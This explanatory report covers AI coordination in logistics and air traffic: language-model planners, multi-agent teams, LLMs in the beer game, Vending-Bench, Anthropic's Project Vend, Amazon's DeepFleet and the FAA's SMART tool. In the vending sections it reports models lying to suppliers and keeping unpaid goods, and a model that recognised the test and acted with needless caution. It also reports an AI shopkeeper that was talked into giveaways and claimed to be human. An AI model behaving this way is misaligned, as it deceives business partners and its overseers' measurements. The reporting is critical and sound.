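The loop greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved nearly everything. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates around a warehouse, the loop cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20%. A model that can solve a puzzle directly may still describe it badly in PDDL. The scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether each plan matched the reference answer. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate for one type of problem varied by 12 percentage points.

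In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) studied how capable the program that chooses the next agent has to be. They kept the loop but replaced the chooser with a much smaller language model, which outputs only a number from 0 to 20 identifying one of 21 agents. They trained it on past runs in which GPT-5-mini had made the choices, using only runs that ended in a valid plan. Three fixed rules make about a third of the decisions, handling obvious cases such as stopping once the plan is valid.

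On PlanBench, a standard collection of planning problems, the small chooser produced valid plans for 94.9% of problems. In the same role, GPT-5-mini produced them for 91.6% and Gemini 3 Flash for 97.8%. The choosing step cost $0.004 per problem with the small model, $0.18 with GPT-5-mini and about $0.06 with Gemini.

This experiment comes close to showing whether a patchwork of agents depends on a general coordinator. The system kept nearly all its ability with a very narrow coordinator, which supports Drexler's view that coordination can be just another service. But many of the agents the coordinator chose among were still general language models, and a general model had supplied its training examples.

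The small chooser also had a checker that marked every finished plan right or wrong, which few dispatchers have. But if the solver ran out of time, Mangannavar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem was impossible or just hard. The agents also couldn't repair problems with numerical quantities, such as fuel levels.

### Planning without a solver

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, showed that some language models can now plan without a solver, which several influential studies had argued they couldn't do. They created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include delivering packages by truck and restacking as many as 477 blocks. Each language model received the tasks in PDDL and had to write whole plans without tools, and a plan checker rejected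 invalid ones. The conventional planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string, so the models could no longer take hints from words such as "truck" and "drive". This makes no difference to a conventional planner, which uses only the formal structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152. Familiar names clearly help, but Gemini mostly did not need them. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle despite the random names, so memory may explain part of the result. But in the four domains where it never did so, its total fell only from 141 to 134.

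The results for individual domains matter more to logistics than the total. On truck deliveries, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 33 of 45 tasks and Gemini solved 30. Gemini solved 34 when the names were disguised, so the two performed about equally in this domain. On Rovers, which involves managing vehicles and their resources, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 tasks and Gemini solved 16. Gemini gained most of its overall lead in domains with repetitive patterns of action, such as making sandwiches for children with allergies.

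The argument for using a solver now rests less on ability than on computing needs and guarantees. The conventional planners often finished within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips. The tests accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when a company needs the shortest plan, and some can prove that no shorter plan exists.

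The plan checker is still useful in either case. Checking a plan is usually far easier than finding one, so a coordinator could run a solver and a language model in parallel and use the first valid plan.

### How small errors build up

Long plans require very low error rates. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step plan succeeds only 60.5% of the time. If checks catch nine errors in ten and the system fixes those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the same plan succeeds 95.1% of the time.

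| Steps in the plan | Success without checks | Success if checks catch nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states three assumptions behind this kind of arithmetic for a central hub that checks other agents' work: errors are independent, a single uncaught error spoils the result, and the hub catches the same share of errors in every subtask. Real operations often violate all three. A wrong unit conversion can damage every later step, while a driver who finds a locked gate may phone the depot and lose only ten minutes. If errors cluster in a few difficult jobs, more plans will be free of errors than the formula predicts, but the flawed plans will have more errors each.

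The checks are also uneven because the plan checker misses mistranslated requests, which limits the gain from better checking. If the translation is right 96% of the time, as it was for the best model that Balyo and colleagues tested, the success rate for 50 steps falls from 95.1% to 91.3%. Even perfect checking of every step would raise it only to 96%. Asking the user a well-chosen question could help more than improving the checks.

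### Dividing the coordinator's work

A coordinator that checks other agents can catch their errors, but exchanging messages with them takes time and computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, measured when this kind of coordination is worthwhile. It compared a single agent with several kinds of team across six tests and 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The teams included centralised ones, in which one agent assigns the work and checks the results, and independent ones, in which the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them.

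| Test | Centralised team, change from a single agent | Independent team, change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +0.2% | −35% |
| Common business tasks | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Operating a computer by text commands | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses the effects on operations. In the Minecraft test, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages between them, although the task needed hardly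 any discussion.

Across all the tests and team designs, teams scored an average of 0.3% lower than a single agent. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of a test. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models exceed 45% on more tasks, so the case for teams may have weakened.

The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the teams' task failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Once they accounted for other factors, error amplification did not significantly predict performance.

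The single agent in this study also had tools, as many as 16 in the business test. A general AI that operated a route solver and a fuel scheduler by itself would count as a single agent, whereas in a centralised team it would direct other language models. The Minecraft losses are a reason not to split one chain of reasoning among several language models, but not a reason to avoid having one language model coordinate narrow programs. In the relief operation, separate agents could look for generators, trucks and unloading sites at the same time, but a single agent with a solver would probably be better at fitting the results into one plan.

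### Delay and stability

Many tests of AI agents, including the ARC-AGI-3 games, pause while the language model works. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that scores on these tests may not predict performance in a game that keeps moving. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction and steering a moving snake. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of them when the clock stopped while it was thinking, but only 14% when the clock kept running. The best of 12 models completed 44% in real time.

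People did better than models in the games, succeeding 72.0% of the time compared with 31.7% for the best model. On web tasks with detailed instructions, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. This was probably in part because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A language model might therefore help a dispatcher most by quickly reading a long notice about a port closure, while the dispatcher or a simpler program handles events that change by the second.

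Delay can be harmless up to a point and then sharply reduce performance. In simulated robot tasks, *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) found that completion stayed near 88% until the delay reached five times its shortest value, then fell to 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty. The tolerable delay varies widely between jobs. A flow manager planning for tomorrow's storm can wait 30 seconds for an answer. In that time, an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 3.75 nautical miles, three-quarters of the usual minimum separation. Some controls in mobile phone networks must respond within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, which is too fast for current language models, according to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026).

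Delay can also make a system unstable, so that its corrections enlarge a disturbance instead of removing it. Suppose aircraft keep arriving for fuel at bases X and Y, and the coordinator's queue reports are an hour old. It sees a long queue at X and sends every new arrival to Y. By the time the reports show the queue at Y, it is even longer than the earlier one at X, so the coordinator switches back to X. Each decision is sensible given the latest report, but the queues swing back and forth all day.

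The usual solution is to combine a slow language model with a fast conventional controller. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey systems of this kind. The language model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, and the controller acts within milliseconds. If the language model doesn't answer in time, the controller keeps the previous settings. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) separates the two further by having the language model write one configuration for each request and leaving every moment-to-moment decision to the controller.

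The controller also needs its own computing time. In the simulated robot study, a motor controller that shared a chip with a language model missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory reduced this only to 72%, because the language model's long calculations still blocked the chip.

Du and Chan outline how engineers might prove that a controller is stable when a language model chooses its settings. Let the ideal setting be *θ\** and the language model's setting be *θ\** + *δ*, where *δ* is its error. If the controller's command changes by no more than *L* times any change in the setting, the command will be wrong by at most *L*|*δ*|. A controller that can absorb disturbances of that size will keep the system near its target, and how near depends on the size of the error and the time between the language model's updates.

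Du and Chan call this a template for designers and say that it is not a theorem. They describe the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

Under this template, the controller can absorb a small error, such as a queue target of six aircraft instead of five, but not an instruction to send fuel to the wrong island. Du and Chan therefore want safety filters to check the language model's settings before the controller uses them. A filter could reject a closed base or a load too heavy for the aircraft, but it would still pass settings that send fuel to the wrong island if that island has an open base with room for the fuel.

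## AI managing supply chains, warehouses and a shop

The queues that swing back and forth between two fuel bases are a small example of a problem manufacturers have known since the 1950s. Jay Forrester of MIT developed the beer game then to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric. It has four players in a line: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much beer to order from the next player up the line, and the factory decides how much to brew. Holding stock costs money, and so does owing beer to a customer. The players all want the lowest total cost, but they can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks to arrive.

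Even sensible players usually produce the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the line. Suppose deliveries arrive immediately and every player tries to end each week with as much beer in stock as its own customer ordered that week. Customers have been buying 100 cases a week, and in week 2 they start buying 105. The retailer orders 105 cases to replace what it sold and 5 more to raise its stock, for a total of 110. The wholesaler's incoming orders have now risen by 10, so it orders 110 cases plus 10 more for stock, or 120, and the increase keeps growing in the same way up the line.

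| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Retailer orders | 100 | 110 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 120 | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 140 | 80 | 110 | 105 | 105 |
| Factory brews | 100 | 180 | 20 | 140 | 100 | 105 |

A 5% rise in sales makes the factory raise production by 80% and then, a week later, cut it to a fifth of its original level. Each player does the arithmetic correctly but treats the previous player's one-off restocking as lasting demand. Delays make this worse in the real game, because players forget about beer that is already on its way and order it again.

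### Language models play the beer game

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of the same language model. They used ordinary commercial and downloadable models, with written instructions and no extra training. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates, who had played in 12 groups under the same conditions.

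The choice of model mattered most. The older GPT-4o mini had about twice the students' costs according to the article's appendix, but about ten times their costs according to the main text. Replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The best set-up used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with selected information, careful instructions and limits on orders. Its costs were up to 67% lower than the students'.

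Long and colleagues also added a central program called an orchestrator. It had access to information from the whole supply chain and gave the players selected facts, but it made no decisions. When it shared only the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. In the invented example, sharing this figure would let all four players base their stock on the 105 cases that customers actually buy, so the factory would brew 125 cases in week 2 instead of 180, then 105 every week after that.

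More information did not always help the AI players. Five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its ups and downs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the stronger models did worse with this than with the current week's demand alone. Sharing stock levels gave the AI players little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to benefit more from it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock levels reduced the bullwhip effect among human players, though it didn't eliminate it. A company therefore can't assume that a screen designed for its human planners will suit a language model.

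The orchestrator did only one of a coordinator's tasks, passing on information, and a short script could pass on a sales figure. The players' job may not require general AI either. The newer models often followed a textbook rule, ordering enough to bring stock up to a target level, which a few lines of code can also do. The article compares the language models only with students, not with such code. Its results show that a language model can handle delayed feedback without special training, but they don't show that a company should use one to place its orders.

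The averages also hide large differences between runs. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had each model play the same 25-week game 30 times:

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
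| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Qwen-3 4B is a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Without help, its average cost was 77% below the students', and with help it was 80% below. GPT-5 mini's average cost without help was 33% below the students'. These savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost considerably more than a typical student team's. A company runs its supply chain only once, so a good average over 30 runs doesn't protect it from a bad one.

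Long and colleagues call this problem "agent bullwhip". They separate it from the ordinary kind with a standard formula. If *q* is the size of an order and *D* is the whole history of customer demand, then

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)].

The first term is the variation caused by customers, and the second is the variation caused by the agents' own inconsistency, which remains even when customers behave identically. Demand was the same in all the repeated games, so the first term was zero, but the retailer's orders still differed slightly between runs. The differences were much larger at the distributor and the factory. They also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in week 3 changes the stock available to everyone in week 4.

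A common remedy for an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, and neither made the results more consistent. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule and keep making the same kinds of error, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel, which simple formulas for compounding errors leave out. Further training that rewarded the agents for low costs across the whole chain helped most. Hard limits also helped and are much easier to add. A fixed budget for each agent, which prevented huge orders in a shortage, cut Llama 4 Maverick's costs by 41% and reduced the variation between its runs from 46% to 37%.

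### A simulated year in the vending business

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the AI safety company Andon Labs, is closer to a dispatcher's job than the beer game, where a player only has to choose one number a week. A language model runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering by email, setting prices and tracking deliveries. In the original tests (Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*), the better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with a model's working memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

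The current version is harder. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. A year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. These are some of the average scores from the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
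|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

All of these models made a healthy profit from $500, but Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, almost four times the best score. Newer models don't always earn more, as Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5.

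Fable 5.2's poor score is the strangest result, since the same model directed more than 1,000 other AI programs to build an operating system. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as possible traps. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained poorly. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor score to this caution. But if a model behaves differently because it recognises a simulation, its score is a poor guide to how it would run a real supply office and could be too high or too low.

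The score also doesn't measure how a model makes its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Such tricks might work for one simulated year, but a real buyer needs the same suppliers next year. They also weren't necessary for a high score, because GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

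### Claude's shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested this in a real shop. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, emailed wholesalers and dealt with customers on Slack, the messaging system. People did the physical work. Anthropic had Andon Labs play the wholesaler and receive all the emails, but did not make this apparent to the model.

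The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free items, and it sold them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't make payments, so every purchase had to go through a person. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

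Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". The shop became profitable, but Anthropic suspects that this happened despite Cash's management.

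Its explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, which matters for any plan to have one AI supervise another. For example, when an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

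Two less dramatic changes worked better. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer, so it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones. A third agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, leaving Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions throughout, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much each change contributed.

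The customers were mostly colleagues having fun, and less friendly ones did more damage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Claude and an AI chief executive started with $1,000. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the model into giving away its whole stock. People would have stronger motives to manipulate a military supply agent.

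Newer models have not yet done well with real money either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203. Three days is very little time to find customers, so the trial tests launching a business more than running one. A ranking that favours the model that does least would also be useless for choosing a supply coordinator, because people go without supplies when a coordinator fails to act.

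### DeepFleet and a million warehouse robots

Amazon's DeepFleet does a much narrower job on a much larger scale. When Amazon announced it in July 2025, the company had deployed its millionth robot and was using robots at more than 300 sites. Many of them carry shelves or parcels across a shared floor. If every robot takes its own shortest path, they block each other, just as the ten aircraft queued at base X. DeepFleet coordinates their movements to reduce congestion, and Amazon said the system would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%.

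Amazon's researchers described the underlying models in a paper that August. They trained the models on movement records from hundreds of thousands of robots to predict where robots will go and how they will get in each other's way, much as a language model learns to predict text. The researchers tried four designs. One of the most promising predicts each robot's next moves from its immediate surroundings, and another represents the floor as a network of connected places. The researchers judged the designs by how closely their predictions matched real movements, and did not measure how many more parcels a warehouse could ship.

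DeepFleet is a narrow system, although Amazon calls it a foundation model, a term people also use for large language models. It can be used in many warehouses, but its work in each is limited to robots, their tasks and the layout of the floor. It can't read a supplier's email or ask why a shipment of generators has arrived without fuel.

The 10% is Amazon's own figure, and its announcement didn't describe the comparison behind it. The figure also covers only travel. If robots' journeys took up 30% of the time between a customer's order and the parcel's departure, a 10% improvement would cut the total by 3%. Even so, that would be worth a lot of money across a million robots. A company with so many similar journeys can also measure a gain of this size quite easily by switching the software on in only some buildings, whereas port strikes are too rare for that kind of comparison.

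A warehouse could use both kinds of AI. Suppose a supervisor writes that spilled detergent has closed aisle 14 until noon. A language model could turn the message into a closed area on the warehouse map, and the routing software could send the robots around it. If the language model closed the wrong aisle, robots would drive through the detergent. If it closed half the building, work would stop. A rule requiring a person's approval to close more than one aisle at a time could prevent that second mistake. Like the budgets in the beer game, the rule would work without anyone predicting which mistake the language model will make.

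## Managing air traffic flow across the United States

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for the way to clear, as a warehouse robot can, so traffic managers try to deal with congestion before flights take off. In the United States they work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs air traffic control. A national command centre in Virginia sets the overall plan with the airlines, and managers at regional and local facilities help carry it out.

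Suppose an airport can normally land 60 aircraft an hour. A storm cuts this to 40 for two hours, but 60 an hour are still due. The queue grows by 20 an hour, so 40 aircraft are waiting when the storm ends. Capacity then returns to 60 and demand falls to 50, so the queue shrinks by only 10 an hour.

| Hours since the storm began | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft waiting | 0 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

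The queue averages 20 aircraft over six hours, which makes 120 aircraft-hours of delay. Two-thirds of that comes after the weather has cleared.

Recovering half of the lost capacity would remove two-thirds of the delay. If the airport could land 50 aircraft an hour during the storm, the queue would peak at 20 aircraft and clear two hours after the storm ended, for a total delay of 40 aircraft-hours.

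When the managers can't find extra capacity, they can still choose where the aircraft wait. If they do nothing, as many as 40 will circle near the airport at once, burning fuel while controllers keep them apart, and some may run low and have to divert. If the managers assign later departure times instead, the same aircraft wait at their gates with their engines off, and none run short of fuel if a storm lasts longer than expected.

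Holding flights on the ground means relying on a forecast. A flight from Los Angeles to Washington takes about five hours, so managers may have to decide before a storm has formed. If the storm never arrives, landing slots go unused because the aircraft that could have filled them are still on the other side of the country.

Queues also form in good weather. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing (2026), a senator complained that airlines bunch their flights into the ten minutes before and after the hour. If 50 aircraft are due in those 20 minutes at an airport that lands one a minute, the last will wait half an hour, whereas none would have to wait if the arrivals were spread evenly over the hour. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, agreed and called the way his agency manages traffic "chaotic".

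### What SMART does

In September 2026 the FAA launched software to give traffic managers earlier warning of such problems. SMART, or Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, comes from Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already made similar software for airline dispatchers. The company's 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million. It also covers replacing the command centre's decades-old traffic flow system, according to the US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

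The department's announcement describes staff searching many screens and spreadsheets for weather and airport data. Bedford said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities had a single picture of the entire national airspace. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts hours to weeks ahead where demand will exceed capacity, and suggests new routes or times for particular flights.

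Some of the extra capacity should come from better weather maps. WTVF's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* explains that the FAA blocks off stormy airspace in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. If SMART can predict where a gap will be and how long it will last, managers can keep open some routes they would otherwise close.

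Several people must review a suggestion from SMART before it affects a flight. Specialists at an office near Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the command centre, which relays them to air traffic facilities, where local staff accept or decline them. The airline can also decline a reroute, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

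SMART is a narrow system, even though it covers a whole country. It does one part of a coordinator's work by combining separate sources into a shared picture, much as the orchestrator in the beer game passed on sales figures without placing orders. It also proposes solutions, but only routes and schedules. People still have to weigh one airline's delay against another's, work out how an unusual message affects the plan, and persuade everyone involved to follow it.

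Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's descriptions of the software show how little the word "AI" explains. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that he called it essentially "dumb AI", while AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* reports that he said it "uses super intelligence".

Duffy and Bedford have more consistently insisted that SMART does not control aircraft. They have an obvious political reason, because a collision near Reagan National Airport killed 67 people in January 2025, and Reagan was among the first three airports to use SMART. But the distinction also matters technically, because the FAA keeps SMART apart from the systems controllers use to separate aircraft. Separation is still the controllers' job, although researchers have tested other software for it. A bad forecast from SMART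 could still overload a controller, but it couldn't change where an aircraft appears on the radar screen.

### Objections to the launch

Limited use began on September 21 at Reagan, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. That day, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan, called on the FAA to suspend it. He accused the agency of using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. In Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had learned that the FAA had neither consulted controllers about the design nor trained them to use it.

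Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, replied in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the project "is not about automating air traffic control". He said the tool is for traffic managers, who make every decision themselves. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later Beyer helped lead a letter asking for a pause. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes his demand for feedback from controllers and independently verified testing. Buckendorf's reply doesn't meet that demand, because he explained who makes the decisions but not how often the software's advice is wrong.

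Other House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually means that a language model makes up facts, but the FAA describes SMART as predictive AI. A wrong forecast is a more likely failure, such as not predicting that a gap in a storm will close before aircraft reach it. Managers would need to know how often such errors happen, which testing could measure.

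The FAA expanded SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 of its regional centres for high-altitude traffic on November 10. The November expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, as lawmakers pointed out in a letter described in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Bedford told Congress on December 1 that airlines and others had asked to test the tool on more routes. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford cited a safety officer assigned to the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems, but didn't name any benchmarks. Unless the FAA sets a standard in advance, it will be hard to tell whether SMART has met it.

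The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce. The FAA says that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged and involves a person at every step. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, replied that if this were true, the aviation unions should be telling Congress the same, "but we are hearing the opposite". Even if the FAA is right about the procedures, leaving the union out may have been a mistake. Reroutes change which aircraft enter a controller's airspace and when, so controllers would be among the first to notice if the new traffic was harder to handle.

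SMART may also not address the most serious problem, the shortage of controllers. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called it "a step in the right direction" but doubted that it would help much with staffing. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short and that many controllers work mandatory overtime. Officials reply that resolving congestion earlier will reduce the stress on controllers, but facilities would still need enough people to staff each shift. The FAA met its 2025 goal of hiring 2,026 new controllers and aims to add 8,900 more by 2028, according to AVweb's *Bedford Discusses 'State of American Aviation' in House Hearing*.

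### Results since the launch

The FAA said that by November 10 SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. The total later passed 200. At 10 minutes each, 200 reroutes save about 33 hours of flying, roughly a quarter of the delay from the imaginary storm above. This is a small gain for a national system, but the trial was short and covered only a few regions for most of it.

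The figures are also hard to interpret. *Cuál es el país que comenzará a usar IA para reordenar vuelos*, a report from the Argentine news site El Destape, notes that the FAA did not explain what it was comparing the flights with. That comparison can greatly affect the figures. In one official account, SMART cut 42 minutes from a flight from Tampa to Dallas. In another, a cargo flight on the same route arrived 12 minutes early. If these were the same flight, the first figure may be relative to the route it would otherwise have flown, and the second relative to its scheduled arrival.

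An average saving per flight can also badly misstate the effect on other flights. Suppose one of the first aircraft due in the imaginary storm takes a shortcut and lands in a free slot just before the storm begins. Every aircraft behind it moves up one place, and the total delay falls by about six hours. If an aircraft in the middle of the queue takes a shortcut and lands ahead of others, only the order changes, and the total delay stays the same. The FAA would learn more by comparing the total delay on similar stormy days with and without SMART.

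Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%, which suggests that staff do turn some down. The figure doesn't show whether they carefully checked the 50 they accepted. Automation bias and good advice would both produce a high acceptance rate, so to tell them apart the FAA would need to follow up both the accepted and the rejected recommendations. Delta also said that 29 of its flights took SMART's reroutes around weather in Atlanta on November 4. That is a large share of the national total, which suggests that most of the benefit may come on a few bad days.

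Bedford's strongest example is hypothetical. He told Congress about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by running SMART on the data available before the storm and checking what it recommends.

### The network fault of November 13

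Three days after SMART went national, the FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* cites an estimate that the stop led to cancelled flights for 1.5 million passengers. The timing raised suspicions about SMART, but the FAA ruled it out as the cause because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. The agency also found no evidence of a cyberattack.

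FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* gives Bedford's account of how the trouble began. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October and tried again on November 13. A fault in the main fibre-optic line, which the technician didn't know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line across the network. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

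According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overwhelmed older equipment. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres. Controllers used the equipment that still worked to safely land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. Stopping departures was expensive, but it kept thousands more aircraft out of airspace that controllers couldn't reliably see.

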